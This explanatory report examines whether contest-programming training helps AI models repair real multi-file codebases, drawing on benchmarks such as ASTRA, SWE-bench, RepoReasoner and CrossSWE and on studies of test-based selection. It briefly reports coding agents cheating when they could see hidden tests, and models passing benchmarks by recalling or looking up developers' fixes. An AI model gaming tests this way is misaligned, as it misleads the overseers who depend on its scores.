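More thinking isn't always better. Wang and colleagues tracked the 8B unified model on LiveCodeBench across training stages, and the preference stage sharply shortened its reasoning while raising its accuracy on easy, medium and hard problems. The instruction-following stage cut another 20% of the tokens while lowering accuracy by about half a point. Much of the original reasoning was evidently unnecessary. The mathematics and contest stages then made the reasoning longer again, and results on the medium and hard problems improved.

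On SWE-bench Verified, the same model gained 2.1 points in the stage that shortened its reasoning and 1.0 in the contest stage, which lengthened it. This suggests that learning to think longer by training on hard contest problems isn't enough to make a model much better at fixing codebases. Each stage changed more than reasoning length, so the result doesn't prove that shorter reasoning is better for repair.

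An agent may also need less advance thinking because it can run the code and see an error if it has misread a file, whereas a contest solver that misreads the problem may never find out. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* trained its model to work in agent scaffolds without a long chain of thought, and kept long thinking for repairs without tools. Adding those tool-free examples to the agent examples raised the model's success rate in OpenHands from 48.9% to 49.9%, and the share of tasks it solved at least once in four attempts from 62.8% to 65.2%. Practice at thinking through repairs may therefore help even when the model later works by trial and error, though the gains are small and the experiment didn't directly compare thinking switched on with thinking switched off.

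Another way to use more computing power on a finished model is to have it try each task many times. Wang and colleagues let their models write up to 32 fixes per task and chose among them using the project's existing tests and tests the model had written. This raised the 14B model's score from 43.1% to 53.8% and the 8B unified model's from 37.2% to 43.6%. The 14B model gained 10.7 points, more than it had gained from all five stages of reinforcement learning.

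### Why effort and transfer are separate questions

Suppose *P*(*M*, *e*) is the project score of model *M* at effort *e*. An effort experiment measures *P*(*M*, high) − *P*(*M*, low). Transfer is the gain from *M* to its contest-trained copy *M*′ at a fixed effort, *P*(*M*′, *e*) − *P*(*M*, *e*). Claude Opus 4.8's 7.7-point gain came from raising effort. It shows that the model can use extra thinking on a codebase, but the model could have learned to do that from contest problems, repositories or office work.

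A flat result like GPT-5.5's doesn't count against transfer either. Contest training might have improved the model equally at every effort setting, and then comparing settings wouldn't show the improvement.

The two questions overlap in one respect, because contest training might make extra thinking more useful. In an invented example, *M* scores 40% on project tasks at low effort and 44% at high effort, while *M*′ scores 41% and 49%. The contest training appears to have added 1 point at low effort and 5 at high effort. A researcher who tested only one setting would find either a negligible effect or a substantial one, and each result would be correct for the setting tested.

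Training can also provide some of the gains that would otherwise take repeated attempts. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* cites an argument by Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning often makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find occasionally. Wang and colleagues' intermediate 14B model fits this argument, since much of its improvement from repair training was in reliability. Its average score rose by 3.9 points, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in four attempts rose by only 1.8 points, from 54.4% to 56.2%.

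The missing experiment on contest training would take fairly few resources, because Nvidia has released the Nemotron-Cascade models and their training data. Another group could train one copy with the contest stage and one without it, then test both on project tasks while varying the thinking limit and the number of attempts. If the gap between the copies grew with the thinking limit, contest training would be giving the model something that helps on codebases when it has enough time to use it. If the gap stayed near half a point throughout, the case for transfer would remain weak even with more thinking time, at least for models of this size.

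## What goes wrong in multi-file work

A benchmark score shows how often a model fails, but researchers have to read the failed solutions to learn why. Failed solutions to project tasks often contain mistakes that couldn't occur in a contest problem. Xing and colleagues describe four failed solutions to ASTRA problems, all by the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. That model's failure rate is now out of date, but its mistakes are easy to follow, and current agents still make some of them.

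### Correct code that nothing called

In ASTRA's Node.js problem, the shop's product catalogue, a request for product records should pass through three parts of the project:

1. The main file, app.js, receives the request and hands it to whichever routers the developer has connected there.
2. A router matches the address, such as /products, to a function.
3. The function, called a controller, does the work, such as saving a product or refusing to publish one that is out of stock.

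GPT-4o wrote a correct router and correct controllers for the products, but it left a placeholder called indexRouter in app.js instead of connecting its own productsRouter. When a test requested /products, app.js passed the request to indexRouter, which had no matching route, so Express returned "404 Not Found" without running the controllers. Every test that needed a working route failed, although a small change to app.js would have fixed the problem.

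Even the mean score therefore gave the attempt almost no credit for code that was mostly right.

A contest solver can't make this mistake, because the judge runs the submitted program directly and no other file has to call it. GPT-4o needed to check that a request could get from one end of the application to the other, and a better algorithm wouldn't have helped.

### Three more failures

The React problem is to build a form with a required company name and an optional number of employees, which must be above zero. The Submit button should stay disabled until the form is valid. GPT-4o's form didn't recheck its validity as the user typed, so the button was sometimes enabled or disabled at the wrong time. It also put error elements on the page when there was no error, which made some tests fail.

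In the Angular problem, a converter has two input fields, each with a menu of units. Both fields should start empty, but GPT-4o set them to 0. Choosing a new unit sometimes updated the wrong field, and empty values caused conversion errors.

The Ruby on Rails problem is a job board where users log in, search for jobs and apply. GPT-4o got registration, login and search right, but it left out the method that identifies the current user, so the application couldn't determine who was applying. It also didn't add the login check to the code that handles jobs, so people could reach protected pages without logging in. The code accepted job listings with required fields left blank.

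The faults fall roughly into four groups:

| Fault | Examples |
|---|---|
| Integration: the parts work but the connection is missing | The product router that app.js never used; the login check that the jobs code never used |
| Framework behaviour: the code doesn't do what React, Angular or Rails needs | No instruction to recheck the form after each change |
| State: the application holds or updates the wrong value | Fields that start at 0; a menu that changes the wrong field |
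| Unstated conventions: the tests expect something the request may not mention | No error element on the page unless there is an error |

Contest practice might help with some of the state faults, since contest tests also fail programs that mishandle empty or extreme input. It would help less with the integration and framework faults. The last group of faults is harder to blame on the model, because a user would probably never notice an empty error element.

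Xing and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations and don't report how common each kind of fault was, so the table can't show which kind lowers models' scores the most.

### Length, format and skill

Xing and colleagues found that the mean score had a correlation of −0.56 with output length and −0.16 with input length. If each of the 65 problems is one data point, the 95% confidence interval for output length runs from about −0.71 to −0.37, so the relationship is unlikely to be due to chance. The interval for input length runs from −0.39 to 0.08, so there may be no relationship.

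Longer solutions may score lower because they offer more chances to go wrong. If each part of a solution has a 97% chance of being right, a ten-part solution is entirely right 74% of the time, and a twenty-part solution 54% of the time. Harder problems may also need more code. The weak result for input length is little evidence about large codebases, because ASTRA's inputs are so short.

o1-preview wasn't the only model that did better with XML than with JSON. So did the other three that Xing and colleagues tested with both formats. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass@1 was 62.74% with XML and 57.50% with JSON, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 58.15% to 53.56%. GPT-4o's small drop wasn't statistically significant. Xing and colleagues suggest that the models had seen more XML in training. Another possible reason is that JSON's special codes make program code awkward to write. Outright formatting errors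 can't be the whole explanation, because o1-preview lost more points than its errors could account for. Some of its code was probably worse too.

The best model also differed by skill. Gemini 1.5 Pro led on controlled components (form fields whose contents the program manages), and o1-preview led on search. Xing and colleagues name a winner for 13 narrower skills, and each of the five models won or shared at least one. They advise choosing a model to suit the project, but the evidence for that is weak, because if the winner of each skill were random, all five models would each win at least one about 74% of the time.

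Sixty-five problems are enough to detect a strong correlation, or a five-point effect when the same model attempts the same problems in two formats, but too few to determine which model is best at searching or sorting.

### What "long context" mixes together

ASTRA gives the model the files it needs, but a solver with a whole codebase has more to do. To block the cancellation of shipped orders in the invented online shop, the solver has to find the files that deal with cancellation, trace an order's status from the database to the cancel button, and make the website and the mobile app apply the same rule. All three tasks are often called "long-context" problems, but a model can be good at one and bad at another.

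Benchmarks that only increase the amount of code don't separate the causes of failure. *LoCoBench* (2025) has 8,000 scenarios of 10,000 to 1 million tokens each, in categories ranging from understanding a design to investigating bugs. *LongCodeBench* (2025), which covers comprehension and repair, reports that performance often falls as the input grows. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) describes LongCodeBench's multiple-choice part and notes that some models lose a lot of accuracy beyond a certain length, while others lose less.

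A model's advertised context limit is a poor guide to how much code it can use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines effective context length as the largest input at which a model still meets a chosen reliability standard on a particular kind of work. It cites a 2025 benchmark, LongCodeU, on which nine models got substantially worse beyond 32,000 tokens, even though their advertised limits ranged from 128,000 to 1 million. They were weakest at understanding how pieces of code relate to each other.

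Agents with tools can avoid part of the problem by opening only the files they need. *LoCoBench-Agent* (2025) reports comprehension scores between 0.71 and 0.75 at every difficulty level and concludes that handling long contexts no longer separates the leading models. That may be too optimistic, because a score that hardly changes with either the model or the difficulty may just be insensitive to both.

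### Finding the files

The most direct way to measure how much having to search for the right files lowers a model's score is to tell the model which files to change and see how much the score rises. *Loc2Repair* (Al Awad and Ivanov, 2026) did this with three mid-sized open models on SWE-bench Verified. Each model attempted all 500 tasks under four conditions: with no hint, with a list of files from each of two small models, and with the files that the reference solution had changed. The agent could still look beyond the files in the hint.

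Across the three models, the success rate was 44.7% with no hint and 52.4% with the correct files. The small models' lists raised it to about 49%, although only about half of the lists were exactly right. Finding the files was therefore part of the difficulty, but providing the correct ones eliminated only 14% of the failures. In 2023, the same kind of help had more than doubled Claude 2's score.

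Providing the correct files turned 230 failures into successes, but 114 tasks went from success to failure. Many of these new failures probably come from variation between runs, since a correct hint shouldn't make a task harder.

Other studies also find that most of the difficulty comes after the search for the relevant code. *Beyond Localization* (2026) reports success rates below 50% even when its repair systems received the correct locations. In *RGFL* (2026), supplying the right files fixed 14 of the 28 cases in which the system had missed them. Repair sometimes went worse when the model was given the exact function instead of only the file, perhaps because it then ignored the surrounding code.

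Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, looked for the earliest step at which each failed attempt went wrong. GPT-5.5 classified the failures, and human annotators agreed with it in at least 87.5% of the cases they checked. Multiplying the reported shares by the number of failures gives these approximate counts for 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

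| Model | Solved | Wrong file | Wrong lines | Wrong fix | Poor checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 126 | 211 | 34 | 121 | 8 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 220 | 124 | 25 | 125 | 6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 329 | 28 | 20 | 111 | 12 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 343 | 25 | 26 | 95 | 11 |

Most of the gain in overall score from the smallest Nemotron model to the largest came from finding the right place in the code. The number of attempts that missed the right file fell from 211 to 28, while the number of wrong fixes barely changed. The largest model was still better at writing fixes. When it reached the right lines, its fix was wrong 25% of the time, compared with 47% for the smallest model. The number of wrong fixes stayed about the same because the largest model reached the right lines in more tasks, about 452 instead of 255.

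A model's ability to find the right files also depends on its scaffold. When Fan and colleagues took away Mistral's tools for reading and searching files and left it only a command line, its success rate fell from 68.6% to 45.4%. The share of failures that began with the wrong file rose from 16% to 41%.

*CODA-BENCH* (2026) reports a similar pattern on data-analysis tasks. The largest source of failure for GPT-5.5 was writing the analysis code (44%), and for the weaker Kimi-K2.6 it was finding the right data (41%).

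However, strong models don't always find the right place to edit. *BC-Bench* (2026) tests repairs to business software written in AL, a specialised language. Claude Opus 4.6 edited the wrong file or the wrong region in 47.7% of its 176 failed attempts. The model had probably seen far less AL than Python in training. The benchmark counts any edit away from the reference solution as misplaced, so some of these attempts may have been reasonable fixes that failed for another reason.

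### Following dependencies

In *RepoReasoner*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow code across files without any search. They ran the tests of 14 Python projects and recorded which files each test used. They then hid a test's expected result and asked a model to work it out. In one example, a test creates a climate model's surface with 90 latitudes and 180 longitudes and asks for the shape of its temperature data. The answer is (90, 180, 1), but the model has to follow the call through several functions and classes to find the extra 1.

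Each model attempted the 858 questions with exactly the files that the test used, and also with files that a keyword search had chosen. These are the shares of correct first answers:

| Model | Exact files | Exact files, rewritten tests | Search results, 10,000 tokens | Search results, 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1% | 65.0% | 58.5% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 66.6% | 58.8% | 54.1% | 55.0% |
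| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 51.9% | 45.9% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 50.8% | 42.0% | 36.0% | 40.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 46.8% | 43.8% | 34.1% | 36.7% |

DeepSeek-R1 got 41.5% of the questions wrong when given search results and 30.9% wrong when given the exact files it needed, so about a quarter of its errors came from not having the right files. Tripling the search results made little difference to the stronger models. It helped Qwen-2.5-14B but hurt Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B, presumably because more results bring in both useful and irrelevant code.

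An AI tool rewrote the tests, changing the input values and expected answers but not the projects' code. Every model did worse, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of memorisation. But they also told the tool to make the tests more complex and consider edge cases, so the new questions may simply have been harder.

The last two models in the table come from the same family, but R1-Distill-Qwen-14B learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. It scored 4 points lower than Qwen-2.5-14B on the original tests and 1.8 points higher on the rewritten ones. Reasoning training may therefore have helped with unfamiliar questions, though the lead is small. Some of the model's errors were not caused by bad reasoning. In over a fifth of them, it gave a name or expression from the code instead of the final value.

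In another task, the models had to list the files that a test uses. When the prompt contained only relevant files, 95% of the files DeepSeek-R1 listed were correct, but it found only 36% of the files on the full list. Wang and colleagues conclude that models identify direct imports but miss dependencies further along the chain. But the 20,000-token limit may have cut some long chains short, which would make the coverage look worse than it was.

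The scores measure how well these models, all from 2025 or earlier, could reason about a codebase without running the code. They don't measure how well the same job would be done by current agents, which could run the test and read the result.

Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DependEval*, scored three abilities separately, using code from 2,683 projects in eight languages. For dependency recognition, a model had to put files in order so that each one came after the files it relies on. For repository construction, it had to plan how files would depend on each other from a description of the project. For multi-file editing, it had to add a feature across two to four connected files. Averaged over the eight languages, the scores were:

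| Model | Dependency recognition | Repository construction | Multi-file editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.7 | 51.8 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.6 | 32.3 | 39.7 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 45.7 | 26.7 | 19.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.3 | 53.2 | 47.4 |

Recognising dependencies and editing seem to be at least partly separate abilities. Of these four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest score for recognising dependencies and the highest for editing, while Phi-4 recognised them slightly better than Claude and edited far worse. These results don't fit neatly with Du and colleagues' claim that models which recognise dependencies well are also good at editing.

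Scores in different columns aren't comparable because each task has its own scoring method. For editing, a language model compared each answer with a human-corrected solution and nobody ran the code, so an edit with a broken connection like the one in app.js could still have scored well.

### Making edits agree

In *CrossSWE*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on 171 tasks that require changes to at least two separate codebases. In one real example, a login service combined several cookies into a single header, so users couldn't stay logged in. The fix required the login service to keep the cookies as a list and the receiving program to send each one on separately. Either change alone would have left the bug in place. For every task, Chen and colleagues ran the tests with each possible combination of old and new code, and they kept the task only if the tests passed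 with all the changes together and failed otherwise.

GPT-6.1 Sol did best, with a success rate of 58.5%. Chen and colleagues also split the tasks that involved two codebases so that the agent had to change only one. GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate on the split tasks was 64.6%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 52.6% on the full tasks and 61.8% on the split ones.

Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of making compatible changes, but some gap would appear even if coordination were effortless. *WideSWE* (2026), a similar benchmark, gives the scoring rule as a product:

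success = *y*₁ × *y*₂ × … × *y*ₙ,

where *yᵢ* is 1 if codebase *i* passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent can do one half of the tasks 70% of the time and the other half 60% of the time. Its average on the split tasks is 65%, but it can't complete both halves more than 60% of the time. A gap of six points therefore doesn't prove that coordination itself is hard.

Chen and colleagues read the failed attempts on CrossSWE and found that mismatches between the codebases were the most common cause of failure, accounting for 44% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures, 41% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's and 29% of DeepSeek's. For example, one side might send data in a form the other wasn't written to handle. The models ran at high reasoning effort, so a low setting doesn't explain the failures. Every task in CrossSWE requires coordinated changes, so mismatches would probably cause a smaller share of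 failures in ordinary work.

### Faults that remain in 2026

*FullStack-Agent* (2026) reports mistakes similar to GPT-4o's on ASTRA among six coding agents that built complete web applications. In frontend tests, the most common fault was a feature that the agent hadn't built (29.7%), followed by a button or other component that did nothing (23.7%). In another 14.3% of cases the website didn't start, and in 9.7% the page couldn't get data from the server. Only 2.7% were syntax errors. The agents could evidently write valid code, but they often left out parts of the application or didn't connect them.

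One early fault can also cause many later failures. *SaaSBench* (2026), which tests agents on complete business applications, describes projects in which a wrong port, a broken database update or a conflict between packages kept the system from running properly, so the features built on top failed too. A count of failed tests would make such a project look full of separate bugs, as one missing connection did in app.js.

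Some of the remaining failures look like reasoning problems. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) examines near misses, attempts that failed only one to four tests, to see whether written notes about the project could have prevented them. In the four cases it describes, the agent wasn't missing any fact about the project. One task in opshin, a compiler, required careful reasoning about data types, and in another the agent implemented a whole optimisation but introduced a subtle bug. Practice on hard contest problems could plausibly help with both.

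It would be less likely to help with a Firebase task that required the software to renew a user's login token before it expired. The agent's code instead waited for a request to fail and then tried again, which is a workable way to handle an expired token but didn't meet the requirement.

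## What changes when the solver has no public tests

With a test to run, the agent would probably have caught the Firebase mistake before finishing. Contest problem statements nearly always include sample tests, but on project tasks the solver usually has to find tests or write its own. Some of the progress on contests came from exploiting public tests, and that part can't carry over to a benchmark like ASTRA.

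### How public tests raise a contest score

A model can write thousands of programs for one contest problem, but the rules limit how many it may submit. In the invented courier problem, the right answer to the sample is 2, so the solver can discard any program that prints 3 without using up a submission.

Suppose a share *p* of the programs is right. If right programs pass a test with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *w*, the share of right programs among those that pass is

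*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*w*).

The organisers' sample is correct, so every correct program passes it (*a* = 1). If 1% of all programs are correct and 10% of the wrong ones pass the sample, about 9% of the programs that pass are correct. Ten submissions drawn at random from those that pass would include a correct program 62% of the time, compared with 10% without the filter.

OpenAI used this idea in o1-ioi, the version of o1 that it trained further for contests. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes how the system competed at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Each olympiad problem has several subtasks worth separate points, and contestants may submit 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each subtask. The system worked in four steps:

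1. It wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, working from a copy of the problem with the other subtasks removed.
2. It wrote more programs to generate random inputs and to check that these inputs obeyed the subtask's limits. It kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it. It then ran every candidate on 256 such inputs and put candidates with identical outputs into the same cluster.
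3. It scored each candidate with a learned scoring function and deducted points for errors on the generated inputs and for failing public tests. A cluster's score was the average for its candidates, minus a penalty for every submission already made from that cluster. OpenAI tuned the deductions on problems from earlier olympiads.
4. It submitted the best candidate from the best cluster, rotating through the subtasks from the hardest down. Once it had solved a subtask, it could also discard candidates for harder versions that gave different outputs on the solved subtask's inputs.

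Clustering doesn't show which programs are right. In the courier problem, programs that wrongly use "less than" would produce the same outputs and form their own cluster. But the system could submit one program from that cluster and move on, instead of wasting several submissions on the same mistake.

On Codeforces, o1-ioi had a rating of 1807 without any of this help, 2092 with only the filter on public tests, and 2214 with the full method. The filter added 285 points, more than twice the 134 points that o1-ioi gained over o1 through extra training.

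At the olympiad, the system scored 213 points, while 50 random submissions per problem would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold. So it had written many correct programs that its selection method missed.

Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, compared several selection methods on the 2025 IOI. They had gpt-oss-120b write 5,000 programs per subtask and kept to the limit of 50 submissions. Random choice scored 300.10 points and choosing from the largest clusters scored 299.87, so an answer's popularity didn't help identify correct programs. The score rose to 446.75 when the model compared pairs of programs from different clusters and the system ranked the clusters by number of wins. A model's own judgement can therefore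 improve selection substantially even when the ranking doesn't use public tests.

### What ASTRA withholds

ASTRA's tests are all hidden, so OpenAI couldn't filter the model's attempts by running them against public tests. Hidden tests alone wouldn't prevent clustering or pairwise comparison, but ASTRA also gives the model no tools and counts each of its 32 attempts equally. Because nobody can pick the best attempt, the score reflects the model's own ability.

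OpenAI used no specialised selection method on SWE-bench Verified either, but it gave each model five tries to generate a candidate fix. The paper doesn't make clear whether a try counted as failed only when the fix was unusable or also when it failed the hidden tests. If failing the hidden tests counted, the scores would reflect success in any of five tries and would be higher than a true pass@1.

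ASTRA's rules also make it less like real work, because developers and current coding agents can run the code and the project's existing tests. Anyone who started the server and requested one page would have noticed GPT-4o's unconnected product router.

Contest training may teach a model to test its own work. That habit could be valuable in a codebase, but it can't help a model that can't run code. A flat ASTRA score would therefore be only weak evidence that the habit doesn't transfer.

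### The test oracle problem

To test its code, a solver has to know the correct result as well as be able to run the program. Software testers call a source of correct results a test oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding one the test oracle problem. A contest's sample output is an oracle for one input. For other inputs, o3 often made its own oracle by writing a slow but simple second program and comparing that program's answers with those of its faster solution.

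For the courier problem, the slow program could try every way of assigning six deliveries to six vans, 46,656 in all. It would be far too slow for 200,000 deliveries, but easy to get right. The solver could then run both programs on small random schedules. If the results differed, at least one program would have a bug, and the "less than" mistake would soon show up. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both programs could be based on the same misreading of the problem.

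One of o3's checks, published by OpenAI, generates random strings of one to four letters, using only *a* and *b*, and reports any case in which the two programs disagree. It makes at most 30 comparisons, but small cases like these expose many common bugs.

o3 developed this strategy on its own during reinforcement learning. When OpenAI later gave o3 the 2024 olympiad problems, it dropped the clustering. Of the 1,024 programs o3 wrote for each problem, OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most computing power. o3 scored 395.64 points, and OpenAI concluded that the model's own checks had made the hand-built selection method unnecessary. The checks probably helped, but o3 had also had much more training than o1-ioi, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from checking.

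*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much contest ratings depend on such help. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini had a rating of 1793 with one attempt per problem and 2334 with ten. OpenAI had reported about 2700 with tools and several attempts. *LiveCodeBench Pro* attributes much of the remaining gap to tools, which let the model fix syntax errors and check its program against a brute-force one. The two evaluations may differ in other ways, but the 2700 rating doesn't measure what the model can do in one attempt without running code, which is what ASTRA tests.

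On contest problems, a solver can check a fast solution against a brute-force one, because the statement fully defines the right output and the hard part is computing it quickly. This check wouldn't help with ASTRA's React form, where speed isn't the difficulty. The tests required that the page have no error element unless there was an error, and a model that didn't know this would make the same mistake in a second version of the form. Similarly, a slower program wouldn't help a solver decide whether a half-shipped order in the invented online shop counts as shipped.

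Some checks work without a known answer because they compare two results. In ASTRA's unit converter, converting metres to feet and back should return the original number. This check might catch a menu that updates the wrong field, but the model couldn't learn from it that both fields should start empty.

### Existing tests, new tests and votes

Most real codebases come with tests of their own. *Agentless* (2024), which introduced the scaffold that OpenAI used for o1-preview, combines these with tests that the model writes and with voting. It generates 40 candidate fixes for each issue and narrows them down in three stages:

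- It runs the project's existing tests on the old code and keeps those that pass. The model removes any that a correct fix might legitimately break. The scaffold then keeps the fixes that fail the fewest of the remaining tests, which are called regression tests because they check that old behaviour still works.
- The model writes up to 40 versions of a reproduction test, which should fail while the bug is present and pass once it is gone. The scaffold discards versions that don't detect the bug in the old code, picks the most common of the rest and keeps the fixes that pass it. If no fix passes, it ignores the test.
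- It strips out comments and differences in spacing, and submits the fix that occurs most often.

GPT-4o generated 40 candidate patches for each of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, and at least one was correct for 126 tasks. Choosing a patch by voting alone solved 77 tasks. Adding regression tests raised this to 81, and adding reproduction tests as well raised it to 96.

The small gain from regression tests isn't surprising, since they can show that a fix broke something but not that it solved the issue. Choosing better regression tests would have helped little, since *Agentless* would have solved only two more tasks with the benchmark's official list of tests that should keep passing.

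The reproduction tests helped more, although many were wrong. GPT-4o produced 213 that detected the bug in the old code, but the developers' own fix passed only 94 of them. In the earlier formula, *a* is 1 for a contest sample but well below 1 for a test that the model writes. *Agentless* reduces the effect of wrong tests by ignoring any reproduction test that every candidate fails.

Wang and colleagues used the same two kinds of test to choose among their Nemotron-Cascade models' repeated attempts, and used voting only to break ties. For the 8B unified model, voting alone levelled off at 39–40%, compared with 43.6% for the full procedure.

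| System and tasks | Simple choice | Full selection | Any candidate right | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, 2024 olympiad | 156 points (random) | 213 points | 362 points | 28% |
| Agentless with GPT-4o, SWE-bench Lite | 77 tasks (voting) | 96 tasks | 126 tasks | 39% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B, SWE-bench Verified | 37.2% (single attempt) | 43.6% | 57.7% | 31% |

The last column divides the gain from selection by the gain that perfect selection would have produced. The starting points differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, selection on project tasks doesn't look much worse than o1-ioi's selection on contest problems, even though o1-ioi had public tests and 50 submissions.

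Existing tests help only if the agent runs the relevant ones. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) counts a test as relevant if SWE-bench uses it to check that existing behaviour still works. One scaffold, MASAI, ran regression tests on more than 85% of tasks but ran the relevant ones on only 4%, compared with 45% for Agentless. Another scaffold reached 100% by running every test in the project, which can take a long time in a large codebase.

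Voting works when right answers agree with each other more often than wrong ones do, but two correct fixes can use different code and split the vote. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) reports that TRAE, one of the stronger systems on SWE-bench Verified, gave up majority voting because results got worse as the number of candidates grew. The scaffold in *SWE-RL* avoids some of this splitting by grouping fixes that pass the same reproduction tests before it votes, much as o1-ioi grouped programs by their outputs.

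*Kozuchi Agent* (2026) makes eight independent attempts and runs the tests from each attempt on all eight fixes. Each fix then has to pass tests that may be based on a different interpretation of the issue. This protects against a wrong assumption made in one attempt, but not one made in all eight.

### How good are the tests that models write?

Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025), in *TDFlow*, came close to measuring how much public tests would help on project tasks. Their system repeatedly proposes a fix, runs the tests and examines each failure. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 94.3% of the tasks when it could see the normally hidden tests and 68.0% when it had to write its own. Three engineers checked 800 runs with visible tests, from this experiment and a smaller one, and found only seven cases of cheating, which Han and colleagues counted as failures.

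Han and colleagues conclude that writing good tests is now the main obstacle to fully automatic repair. The system solved 93.3% of the tasks for which all its own tests were valid, meaning that they failed on the old code and passed with the reference solution. But issues that are easy to write a test for may also be easy to fix. The hidden tests also contain requirements that the issue leaves out, such as the exact wording of an error message, so the 26-point gap includes the value of a fuller specification. The gap is also larger than would be expected from a few public samples, because the system was given the same tests that determined its grade.

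The scaffold still matters when the solver has good tests. Han and colleagues gave five systems the hidden tests from SWE-bench Lite and the same model, GPT-4.1. OpenHands solved 47.8% of the tasks, Agentless 61.0% and TDFlow 88.8%.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, examined the tests themselves. They collected 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect fixes for 619 tasks, had coding agents write tests from the issues, and ran those tests on every fix. These are the results for three of the agents:

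| Model | Wrong fixes rejected | Right fixes accepted | Tasks with every verdict correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |

The last column is a very strict standard, because a task has about 133 candidate fixes on average and the tests must also detect the original bug. It is more worrying that GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected half of the correct fixes. Lu and colleagues had removed the tasks for which tests were easiest to write, so results on ordinary issues would probably be better. They also counted a fix as correct if it passed the benchmark's official tests, which contain errors.

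In one task, the Caddy web server failed to start when its settings listed several default addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test detected the bug and accepted the reference solution. However, it didn't check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so it accepted a wrong fix. It also rejected a correct fix because it required an error when the list was empty, which the official tests don't require. The issue mentions neither the order nor the empty list, so better reasoning about the code might not have helped the model work out what to test.

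Tests this unreliable can still be useful for choosing among many candidates. If half the candidates are right and GPT-5.6 Sol's average rates apply, the formula implies that about 81% of those that pass are right. But an agent with a single, correct fix would see it fail the agent's own test half the time, and might then replace good code with bad. Acceptance rates also vary widely between tasks. The tests accepted every correct fix on 28.59% of tasks, so they must have rejected well over half of the correct fixes, on average, on the others.

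This may explain why writing tests seems to matter so little when an agent makes one attempt. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. GPT-5.2 created new test files on 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

Chen and colleagues then changed the instructions about writing tests. When they asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it solved 359 of the 500 tasks, the same number as before, with 27 newly solved tasks offsetting 27 it no longer solved. When they told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write any, it solved 304 tasks instead of 317 and read 49% fewer tokens. None of the differences in success was statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the change in Kimi K2 Thinking's success rate runs from a loss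 of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so its tests may have helped somewhat. The agents could still run the project's existing tests.

The files that agents call tests often don't check the code at all. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about four statements that print a value for every one that checks a value. An agent can print a value without specifying the right answer in advance, then decide whether the result seems reasonable, as a developer does while debugging.

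Training on test writing may still improve repair. Lu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on records of agents fixing code, and trained another copy on the same records plus examples of agents writing tests. They chose the examples whose tests best separated right fixes from wrong ones. With the largest set of examples, the average success rate rose from 67.5% to 71.8% on SWE-bench Verified and from 46.6% to 50.7% on SWE-bench Pro. But the second copy had 4 billion extra tokens of training data, and Lu and colleagues didn't compare it with a copy given the same amount of extra repair data. Some of the gain may have come from more practice with codebases rather than learning to write better tests.

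## Audits of hidden tests and leaked answers

Lu and colleagues, like nearly everyone who uses SWE-bench, relied on its official tests. Audits in 2026 found that these tests often reject correct fixes and sometimes accept wrong ones. Models can also pass without solving the problem, by remembering the developers' fix from training or by looking it up.

### Why the tests fit the developer's change

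The developers who discuss and fix a problem settle many details that the user's report doesn't mention, such as the name of a new function, and their tests can depend on these details. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that such tests exist to validate one specific change, not to accept any good solution.

Ideally, a fix would pass the hidden tests if and only if it satisfied the task description. The checks in SWE-bench's construction show only that the reference solution passes and the old code doesn't, so the tests could still fail a correct fix or pass a wrong one.

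OpenAI sorts the defects that cause these errors into four groups:

- An **overly strict test** demands an implementation detail that the description doesn't mention.
- An **underspecified prompt** leaves out behaviour that the hidden tests require and that a solver couldn't reasonably infer.
- A **low-coverage test** checks too little of the requested change, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- A **misleading prompt** contradicts the tests or points the solver towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the description asks for one space and the hidden test expects two.

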